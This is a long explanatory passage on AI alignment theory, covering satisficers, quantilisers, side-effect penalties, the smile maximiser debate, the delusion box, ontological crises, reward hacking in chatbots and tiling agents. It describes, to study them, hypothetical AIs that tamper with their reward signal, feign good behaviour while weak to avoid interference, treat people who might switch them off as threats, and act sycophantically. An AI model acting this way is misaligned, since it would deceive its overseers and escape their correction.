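In some situations, a satisficer can reach its threshold only by acting as a maximiser would. One reader of the 2011 post imagined Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes through to a final round, where the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss her expected total is 8.5, below her threshold. If she rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will hold out for the 10, and her expected total is 9. Sally could avoid the rewrite by choosing a whole strategy in advance, but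 the only strategy that reaches her threshold is the one a maximiser would follow. A lower threshold would remove the problem in this example.

A threshold on expected utility also allows odd gambles. A plan with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips meets Sally's threshold because its expected total is 10, even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. The designer can block such plans by capping the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add no utility. But an agent that maximises a capped utility has the earlier problem of endlessly recounting its paperclips.

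*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that aims for a total between a lower and an upper limit. Before each action, the agent shifts this range up or down to fit what that action makes achievable, and narrows it if necessary. Handing the job to a maximiser would overshoot a range well below the maximum, so this design avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer does. But the range applies to the expected total, so an even chance of making no paperclips or two million counts the same as making exactly one million. Keeping the expected total within the range also doesn't limit the agent's side effects.

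Yudkowsky also doubts that developers would stop at an easygoing AI. One that can't solve hard problems is not the most profitable kind, so even if a company built it, that company or a competitor would go on to build one that tries harder.

### Charging the agent for side effects

Another repair keeps the maximiser but makes it pay for changing the world. Its score becomes

task score − λ × side effects,

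where λ is a number that sets how heavily side effects count. This works well with a limited goal. The million-clip agent gains less than a millionth from all its recounting, so a very small charge for taking over a power station is enough to deter it. If the task score rose with every paperclip, the same charge would soon be negligible.

It is hard to measure side effects without listing everything people care about. One method, Turner's attainable utility preservation, uses a set of other goals, which need not be ones that people hold. For each goal, the agent compares how well it could pursue that goal after taking an action with how well it could if it did nothing. Its penalty is the average size of the difference. The penalty would be high for taking over a steelworks, which would make the agent better at pursuing many goals, and low for bending a piece of wire, which would change very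 little.

Such a penalty depends on the agent's own abilities, which are only a rough guide to harm. Killing someone quietly might hardly change what the agent could achieve. The agent might also build a helper that does the damage while its own abilities stay the same. The designer must also choose λ, and if it is too high, the agent makes no paperclips.

One commenter on the reading-group guide thought all this was unnecessary, because the designer could ask for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world". An AI that couldn't understand the second half of that order, the commenter argued, would have no better chance of understanding "ten paperclips". This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that every added condition must have a fatal loophole. But the second half is harder to specify. Making paperclips uses steel and electricity, so it always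 disturbs the world a little, and somebody has to decide which disturbances count. Soares said in his talk that he could not make a smarter-than-human AI that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, even with an arbitrarily large computer.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser, an agent that makes limited use of its utility function (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). The agent starts with a base distribution, which gives a probability for each possible action, such as how likely a human would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base probabilities. A 0.1-quantiliser picks from the top 10%.

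Discarding the other 90% makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as high, provided harm can't be negative. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million for making paperclips would lead to disaster, and the utility function mistakenly ranks that plan first. A maximiser is certain to choose it. A 0.1-quantiliser chooses it once in 100,000 times, and a 0.01-quantiliser once in 10,000. A smaller q gives better paperclip plans but less protection, and when q is one in a million, the quantiliser is also certain to choose the disastrous plan.

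This guarantee holds only if the benefits that the utility function leaves out are limited. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that without this condition a quantiliser can have a worse guarantee than imitation of the base distribution, or none at all. The quantiliser may discard ordinary actions that are valuable because of a benefit the utility function omits.

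Carey also tested quantilisers, trained on human play, in three small simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, but the real aim was for it to keep moving without falling. Ordinary reward-maximising agents exploited the faulty reward in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilisers. But a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, and the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The results give modest support to quantilisation, which is meant to improve on imitation.

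The guarantee also weakens when the agent makes many choices. A 0.1-quantiliser that chooses six times in a row can make a particular sequence of choices up to a million times as likely as it was in the base distribution. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

This approach depends on a trustworthy base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where one would come from. Human behaviour is the natural source to learn it from, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a problem with a closely related method, which penalises an agent for departing from a learned imitation of a trusted person. In a situation unlike any before, a careful imitator can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to behaviour that is simple to describe, such as pursuing maximum reward by any means, even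 if the person would never behave that way. The agent can therefore behave normally until something unprecedented happens and then pursue its reward with only a small penalty. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented events more complicated, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run.

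A quantiliser could be up to 1/q times as likely to make the same mistake. If the imitator gives a catastrophic plan one chance in a thousand, a 0.01-quantiliser might choose it one time in ten.

A simpler method similar to quantilisation is already used with language models. The system generates N answers and keeps the one that scores highest, so no answer is more than N times as likely as it would be if the system generated only one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that this method can still be exploited when the scores are accurate only for typical answers, and its remedy is to lower the scores of answers the scorer is uncertain about. How to train an actual quantiliser is still an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

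MIRI suggests that a quantiliser can avoid the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Building one is a good way to pass a threshold, but a quantiliser will rarely do it if it is very unlikely under the base distribution. It may not be that unlikely, since human engineers write optimising programs all the time. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds new agents, so the safeguard might not carry over to its successors.

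## The smile maximiser

### Hibbard's proposal

The smile maximiser comes from an attack on a real proposal for making AI safe. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He thought that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could not control a superintelligence, because rules are always ambiguous and the machine might look for loopholes like a very clever lawyer. He wanted machines to be motivated instead by unconditional love for all humans.

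Under his plan, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more capable ones as basic values, so that people's happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it. The machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too.

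Hibbard proposed more than counting smiles. He also warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number, such as average human happiness, because a machine can raise an average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the plan as an example of technical failure. In it, engineers train a network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. Yudkowsky asked whether the network would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile and, if a superintelligence used the network as its values, whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". As in Bostrom's version of the paperclip story, the developers install the wrong goal themselves.

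Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that the story contradicts itself because its AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even simple networks can learn that difference and that Yudkowsky must have known it. In an email during the same dispute, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness.

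### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of friendliness, and he agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two faces apart. Almost any system could, because this only requires checking whether two images have the same pixels. Classifying them also requires a rule for what counts. Yudkowsky pointed out in an email of 12 June 2006 that an image carries no tag marking it as a good example, so the rule has to come from somewhere else.

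He illustrated this with two small sets of data, which he reused in *Magical Categories*. The AI trains on the first set, where people have labelled every item. It meets the second set only after it has become a superintelligence. At least two rules fit all the labels:

| | Label in training | Rule 1: smiling people | Rule 2: anything shaped like a smiling face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smiles | Positive | Positive | Positive |
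| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Molecular smiley faces | None, the AI has not seen any | Negative | Positive |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | None, the AI has not seen any | Negative | Negative |

An AI that has learned the second rule can describe every difference between a person and a molecular smiley face. It still counts both as smiling, much as someone sorting paintings would count the *Mona Lisa* as smiling even though she is only paint.

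Many different rules can fit the same labelled images. An image of four pixels, each black or white, can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide those forms into positive and negative. If a teacher labels ten of the forms, the other six can still be divided in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Yudkowsky's example is an image of 256 by 256 pixels, which can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, so any training set people could collect would leave the classification of almost all of them undecided. Which rule the AI learns then depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others.

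Yudkowsky also tells an old story about the US Army, though he never traced its source and it may not be true. Researchers trained a network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, which then classified another 100 photos perfectly. But the network did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. In his email, Yudkowsky argues that if the army had wanted a weather detector and got a tank detector from the same photos, it would have thought that network stupid too. People call a rule stupid when it is far from the one they had in mind. A larger network trained on the same photos could make the same mistake.

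*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, which discusses the case under the title "The Smiley Tiling Berserker", objects that such arguments depend on a strange definition of "intelligence". This is similar to Müller and Cannon's objection to the paperclip maximiser. But the point about classification doesn't depend on a strange definition, since two equally intelligent people can sort the same pictures by different rules.

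Hibbard gave his strongest reply on 15 June. He argued that people constantly rely on agreeing about what things are, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify things as they do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. Almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human. Some cases are ambiguous, but people disagree about those too.

This does deal with the example, because programmers who are worried about molecular smiley faces can show the AI pictures of them labelled negative. But it is less effective against the general problem, since programmers can only label cases they have thought of. Yudkowsky illustrates this with life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off a ventilator is murder, because nobody there was breathing with the help of a machine, so the considerations that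 the question raises had not come up.

Correction might also come too late. In an earlier email, Yudkowsky argued that a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody frowns at it for making them. By the time it can, an enormous number of tiny smiles far outweighs the programmers' frowns. The AI also wouldn't check whether its programmers had meant this. "The AI is not given the code, to look it over," he wrote, because the AI is the code. His argument about timing assumes that the AI goes from harmless to unstoppable without a stage in which it makes such mistakes on a small scale. If there is such a stage, Hibbard's feedback might work.

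### A perfect smile detector

Yudkowsky's second objection assumes that the detector accepts every facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and rejects all others. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is strong enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

The detector correctly classifies these as smiles, but a smile is only a proxy for happiness. Smiles usually accompany happiness because happiness causes them, yet a strong enough agent can produce smiles without making anyone happy. The argument still holds if voices and body language are added, as Hibbard did, because the agent can produce those without happiness too.

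A reader of *Magical Categories* noticed that if the AI's utility rises with every smile, the smiles it gets by pleasing its programmers while it is weak add almost nothing to that utility. Ten programmers who each smile a hundred times a day would produce 3.65 million smiles in ten years, and a factory that made a million smiling faces a second would match that in under four seconds. An AI that understood its situation would therefore behave well mainly to keep its programmers from interfering. For example, it might avoid disturbing ways of producing smiles and tell the programmers that it had grasped the morality behind its training.

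In the 2006 exchange, Hibbard quoted a 2004 revision of his design, in which the machine never stops learning what happiness looks like. One set of processes learns to recognise happiness and earns reward when people agree with its judgements. Another learns how to act and earns reward when people are happy, by the standard the first has learned. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, arguing that the AI could mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

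Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design. In it, the machine counts dead people as maximally unhappy and gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. It combines people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason to change the size of the population, and it learns what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky compared these changes to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That was too dismissive, since the rule about the dead removes the incentive to kill unhappy people, but nothing in the design stops the machine from altering people.

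Hibbard later accepted this in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). He wrote that his AI would modify humans so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction", his later phrase for its goal. He called this the true error in his idea and said it made the argument about smiley faces moot. The error is quite different from mistaking a molecule for a person, so he conceded nothing on that point. It is much closer to Yudkowsky's second objection, and in one way more troubling, because people altered to be easily satisfied really are satisfied, while a person with a wired-up face may be miserable. If people also care about not being altered, even a perfect measure of satisfaction would not detect what is wrong with altering them.

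### Wanting smiles and wanting the signal

For a machine that learns from rewards, tampering with the signal that indicates people are smiling may be easier than changing anyone's face.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world and lets the agent change its observations however it chooses. They ask which of four kinds of idealised agent would use it. All four would need more computation than any real machine could perform.

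The first is an agent that tries to maximise a reward signal, which is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with its other observations. It can program the box to make that number always 1. Suppose it believes with probability P that the box exists, and that without using the box it would get an average reward of r. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in any world without a box. So it will use the box at the latest when

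P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that gets 0.5 on average from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box is there. An agent that averages 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure, because it has less to gain from the box.

For the second agent, observations alone determine whether it has reached its goal, so it programs the box to show it success. The third tries to predict its observations, so it makes the box produce monotonous ones. Only the fourth, which seeks knowledge, mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

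By contrast, an agent that wants smiling faces in the world would refuse the delusion box. It can foresee that it would believe there were many smiles when there were few, and it cares about the actual number. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explains his own refusal to take methamphetamine in the same way. He predicts from his model of the world that as an addict he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now. He proposes defining an agent's utility in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. This requires an accurate model, but so does almost everything else an agent does. Hibbard illustrates the danger of an inaccurate model with someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

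The discussion has now produced three agents that can all look like Hibbard's machine while they are weak:

| What the agent's utility depends on | What it does once it is strong | Does it use the delusion box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling human faces | Forces people to smile and makes more faces | No |
| Anything in the world that its detector would accept | Makes the smallest thing that passes | No |
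| The reward signal it receives | Fixes the signal at its maximum | Yes |

Hibbard described his machine in terms of reinforcement, so the third row may fit his proposal better than the story about smiley faces does. Such an agent has no use for a galaxy full of smiley faces or anything else, but it would not necessarily stay idle once its signal was at 1.

Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that. They next consider agents whose code the environment can change, so that an agent can in effect die. In a simple version, the reward-seeking agent's best behaviour is exactly the same as that of an agent that wants only to survive, because the reward-seeker gets a reward of 1 for as long as its code is intact. Unlike the second and third agents, it can rewrite its reward and leave its other observations alone, so it does not have to blind itself to danger. Ring and Orseau mention several ways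 the agent with a goal could find a safe place to use the box, including hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats. A reward-seeker could want a safe place for the same reason, and people who might switch it off would be one of the threats.

The two problems need different solutions. Making the signal tamper-proof deals with the third agent but not the first two, because they never aimed to tamper with it.

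### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Defining a goal in terms of a model of the world creates another problem, because the agent may replace the model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls the model an ontology and describes an agent that has learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, so its new model may not include them. It can't plan until it has worked out what its goal means in the new model.

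Defining the goal entirely by what the agent observes would avoid the crisis, because the range of possible observations stays the same when the theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about what happens in the world, and a signal is only a proxy for it. Another problem is that the delusion box can fake observations. An agent that never changed its ontology would also avoid the crisis, but de Blanc doesn't think it would be very powerful.

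His own method is to translate. For each state s in the new model, the agent works out how likely it is that each state o in the old model corresponds to it, and then averages the old utilities:

new utility of s = Σ P(o corresponds to s) × old utility of o.

To find these probabilities, the agent looks for translations in both directions that make the two models match as closely as possible. If it translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as if it had made the prediction in the original model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

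de Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends with the two ends and the second and fourth places with the second and third of the old corridor. The middle place corresponded about equally to either of these. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 for the new right-hand end and 0 for everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

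If the goal had been to stand one place short of the right-hand end, the same translation would give 1 for the fourth place and about a half for the middle one. That is still sensible, but the agent now gives partial credit for something its designers never considered. This hardly matters in a corridor of five places. But a superintelligence that moved from a model made of faces to one made of molecules would have to decide how closely each of an immense number of molecular arrangements corresponds to a smile. As a maximiser, it would look for the arrangement that gave the most credit for the least matter. A translation based on what the old model could predict and observe may not distinguish a face from a good enough copy.

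de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. He adds that humans go through such crises as well, and suggests finding out how they reinterpret their values. People went on valuing warm rooms after they learned what heat was, so a new theory need not ruin an old goal.

### What language models changed

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about networks that nobody had built. A 2026 language model can explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person, and why nobody wants their face wired into a smile. If Hibbard's engineers used one as their happiness detector, it would reject both of Yudkowsky's examples.

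Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, should lead Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger to think alignment easier than they once did. He accepted that people at MIRI had never expected AIs to misunderstand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them. His argument was about whether developers could obtain a function that rates outcomes about as well as a person would. This requires more than an AI that understands human values, since such an AI might lie about them or keep silent. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly when asked, and Barnett thought they approached those of an average human.

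He then shows that MIRI also treated this as a hard problem. Soares told the story of Mickey Mouse's broom and blamed the objective function for leaving out other things Mickey cares about. In 2016 Soares also wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". *Magical Categories* supports Barnett's reading, since Yudkowsky wrote there that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". Yudkowsky also mocked the idea of training a network on winning and losing chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. Networks have since learned to play chess and Go in roughly that way, though the strongest programs also search through possible moves.

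The usual reply is that the hard part was always making an AI care about human values. Barnett himself quotes Soares, who remembers people arguing that an AI could of course work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia, "but the hard bit is in making it care". MIRI's technical agenda uses contraception to show that someone can fully understand a purpose without sharing it. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not then decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

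That is true, and Barnett had already granted it. It shows that his argument does not solve alignment, but it does not show that the part he discusses was easy all along. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. Barnett guesses they expected this ability to arrive only shortly before AI matched humans in general, which would have been too late to help with safety.

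When Barnett restated his view a year later, he put more weight on behaviour. He wrote that many people who thought about AI safety around 2015 expected an AI to receive a fixed goal and follow it to its logical extreme. Language models usually do what the user meant. This is some evidence about what a system does with its knowledge as well as what it knows, so anyone who says that a particular model "knows but doesn't care" needs separate evidence for that claim. But an assistant that follows ordinary instructions has not had the smile maximiser's opportunities, and its good behaviour doesn't establish what it would do with them.

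A more serious difficulty for Barnett arises when a maximiser uses the function. If a language model rates even one outcome in a million far too highly, people asking about everyday choices will almost never notice, but a maximiser will seek out that outcome, as in the comparison with quantilisers. The language model also rates descriptions of outcomes, so the agent could score well by producing a misleading description of a bad outcome.

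Barnett expected someone to demand better than human accuracy and thought that standard unreasonable. He cites Yudkowsky's essay about a badly worded wish, in which the judgements missing from the wish are ones an ordinary person would make. This is a persuasive reading of the essay, but the accuracy a function needs depends on how hard something will search for its errors, and an average person's judgement has never been tested by a superintelligence doing so. Language models have therefore removed much of the objection about teaching categories, but the objection about maximising a proxy is about as strong as before.

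*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values are mostly implicit and come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts. If so, no single utility function can capture them. Barnett could accept much of this, since he thinks the complexity of human values means that an AI has to learn them from people instead of having a programmer write them down.

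### Thumbs-up as a proxy

Chatbot developers now do something quite like Hibbard's two stages. They ask people which of several answers they prefer, train a network called a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. This can make the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways models raise their scores without doing what developers wanted, explains that reward models have trouble distinguishing helpfulness from mere agreement. It cites evidence that sycophancy increases significantly during this kind of training.

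When a language model gives in to a user on a matter of fact, it may be putting too much weight on whatever is in its context rather than seeking approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also shift their answers towards positions attributed to sources other than the user, especially sources presented as more reliable.

Meta has tried a proxy even closer to a smile. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained networks to predict users' reactions to messages, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. The reactions were noisy even after extensive filtering, so the main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. Meta ended up using predictions of a thumbs-up, and of whether the user would keep chatting, only to select training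 examples. It also filtered the annotators' data to remove pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer answers just for being long or cheerful. To guard against reward hacking, Meta judged new versions partly with a second preference model that had not supplied the reward.

The overall aim was to increase engagement. In week-long trials, seven of the eight models that Meta released after the launch beat the one they were compared with on this measure, and the best raised the depth of engagement by 19.4%. Engagement is itself a proxy, since people can spend longer with a chatbot without being better off. But Meta gathered new data after each release and used it to train the next version, so if a model learned to exploit the measure, its developers had a chance to correct the next one. Yudkowsky expected such corrections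 to come too late for a superintelligence.

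## Tiling agents: keeping a goal through successive versions

An agent that can rewrite its own code could also rewrite its goal. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the agent would judge any such change by the goal it already had, which gives it a reason to keep that goal.

This argument covers only deliberate changes. An agent that wants to keep its goal could still lose it by mistake when it rewrites itself or builds a smarter successor. If each new version has a 1% chance of ending up with a different goal, the original goal has a 37% chance of surviving 100 versions and almost no chance of surviving 1,000. The agent also can't check a smarter successor by predicting everything it will do, because it would then already be as capable as the successor.

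A paperclip maximiser and an agent that cares about people both face this problem, so both have reason to be tiling agents. Researchers at MIRI worked on it because a safe AI is not much use if the next AI it builds is dangerous, but a working method would help a paperclip maximiser just as much.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simplified version of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action only after proving that it will either achieve the agent's goal or change nothing important. The agent writes its proofs in a formal theory, T, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one such theory.

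Suppose that this agent, the parent, could build a child that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Building the child is an action like any other, so the parent must first prove that it serves the goal. By inspecting the child's code, the parent can prove this:

The child will take an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal.

But it needs to prove this:

The child will take an action only if the action serves the goal.

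To get from the first statement to the second, the parent has to know that whatever the child proves in T is true. Since the parent also uses T, it has to trust its own theory.

The parent could avoid the question by predicting and checking each of the child's actions itself, but then the child could never do anything the parent had not thought of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to approve the child through general reasoning about how it decides. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

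The parent has to prove within T that T can be trusted, which is difficult even though trusting T looks like a small step. People who use Peano arithmetic, for example, believe that its theorems are true and would expect a child that used it correctly to be right.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory can rarely prove that its own proofs are reliable. If a theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic proves "if P is provable in this theory, then P", then it already proves P.

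The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that T proves "if P is provable, then P".

1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to "if L is provable, then P".
2. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P", because the two are equivalent. "L is provable" is provable as well, because T is strong enough to verify any proof in T. Together, these two statements make P provable. All of this reasoning fits inside T, so T proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
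3. By assumption, T also proves "if P is provable, then P". Combined with step 2, this means that T proves "if L is provable, then P".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves "L is provable". With step 3, this gives P.

P can be any statement, including "0 = 1". If a theory included the principle that everything it proves is true, it would include "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. An agent that fully trusted its own theory in this way would therefore be using an inconsistent theory. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, the agent could prove that melting down its only factory would produce paperclips.

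More limited trust does not help the parent much. Suppose it wants to prove that if the child proves buying steel serves the goal, then buying steel does serve the goal. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this only if it can already prove that buying steel serves the goal. So it can vouch for the child only on actions it could have approved itself. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, defeats the purpose of building a smarter child.

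The obstacle makes the parent refuse to build a child that would have served its goal well. The parent cannot prove that it and the child are both reliable, although someone reasoning in a stronger theory might be able to.

### Three generations

An agent can trust a theory weaker than its own. Let T+1 be the theory T with an added axiom that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T+1 can approve a child that uses T. Similarly, T+2 adds the axiom that whatever T+1 proves is true. A family that starts with T+2 then looks like this:

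| Generation | Theory it uses | Strongest theory its child can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | T+2 | T+1 |
| Second | T+1 | T |
| Third | T | Something weaker than T |

Starting higher only delays the problem. A family that begins with T+1,000,000 reaches T after a million generations. If the first agent uses a theory that combines T+1, T+2 and so on for every whole number, its child must still use one of those theories, such as T+5,000, and the countdown from there is finite. Adding more levels of infinity does not help, because any such countdown ends after finitely many steps.

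Each step down also leaves the child worse at mathematics than its parent, when the aim was to make it better. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new branches in reply. The player eventually wins, whichever heads they cut. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but it cannot prove it for all heights at once. It can prove that a proof exists for every height, so an agent that also trusts Peano arithmetic can conclude that the player always wins, but its child, which uses Peano arithmetic alone, cannot.

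### Ways round the obstacle

One repair that fails is to loosen the test, so that an action counts as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. T can then prove, for any action, that if the action is provably acceptable, it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, including disastrous ones.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two repairs that work in principle. The first is an endless hierarchy of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory supports trust in the next. If the trust were unconditional, this would fail too. Anyone could turn a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁ by adding one to every index, so trust in T₁ would amount to trust in T₀ itself. The repair therefore makes each step conditional. Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, and an agent that uses Tₙ may trust Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not encode a proof of a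 contradiction in standard set theory. The agent can check this for any particular n but cannot prove it for all n, so it cannot add one to every index.

Every theory in this hierarchy includes T, so no generation uses a theory weaker than T. However, T₀ proves that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every number. An agent that uses T₀ therefore concludes that the condition fails for some number, which means that standard set theory is inconsistent. Almost no mathematician believes this, and a designer would not want a powerful agent to reason from it.

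The second repair, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory has an extra symbol, k, for a whole number whose value the axioms don't specify. An added axiom states that if k is greater than zero, anything the theory proves is true when k − 1 replaces k. So if the child proves that an action is safe for the next k steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps, provided that k is positive.

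This theory is consistent whatever number k stands for. If k is 0, the added axiom is trivially true. If the theory holds when k is some number n, then everything it proves is true for n, which is what the axiom requires when k is n + 1. The theory therefore holds for every whole number, and an outside observer can conclude that the agents are safe for any finite number of steps. The agents cannot draw this conclusion because they cannot prove that k is positive. It is also unclear what k would mean to a real agent, or why a rational agent would believe the axiom about it. Both repairs show that the obstacle is not absolute, but neither is a plausible way for an AI to think.

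The obstacle is easier to avoid if the agent has one set of rules for changing its own mind and another for acting on the world. But an agent's mind runs on physical hardware, so an agent whose rules forbid some internal change could still build a machine that makes the change by altering that hardware. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want an agent to treat itself as part of the world.

Sensors add another difficulty, because the child will learn facts that the parent did not know when it approved the child. The parent could check the child's reasoning for every possible combination of readings, but 20 sensors that each report yes or no have more than a million combinations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give a method that needs less checking, in which the child's parent reasons in set theory, the grandparent in a stronger version of it, and so on back through earlier generations. As before,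 each generation's theory is weaker than its parent's, though they suggest that parametric polymorphism might also solve this problem.

### From proofs to probabilities

A paperclip maximiser, as usually defined, would build a successor whenever that raised the expected number of paperclips, without waiting for a proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent might be very confident in its successor without running into the obstacle. However, he did not show that any particular kind of agent tiles.

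Probability also creates a difficulty because new information can turn a good bet into a bad one, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else an agent learns. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and someone offers to toss a fair coin and pay $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The bet is worth $30, so the agent accepts. But if it learns that the coin has landed on tails, the bet is worth only $10 and it should refuse. A parent therefore has to trust what information its child will gather as well as how the child reasons. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff dealt with this by requiring the child to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts, which makes the probabilities unnecessary.

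In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the problem for agents that maximise expected utility. By their definition, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if, given the chance, the first would not prefer to modify the second. An agent tiles if its earlier selves trust its later selves. The same definition of trust applies to people deciding whether to leave an AI as it is, and to an AI deciding whether to interfere with people who want to shut it down.

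The agents in these results use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew which situation it would face. A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows why this matters for tiling. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands on heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands on tails, Omega pays $100 to anyone who would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

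½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45.

Once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the toss, that agent would have preferred to rewrite itself into one that pays, so it does not tile. The updateless agent pays without needing to rewrite itself.

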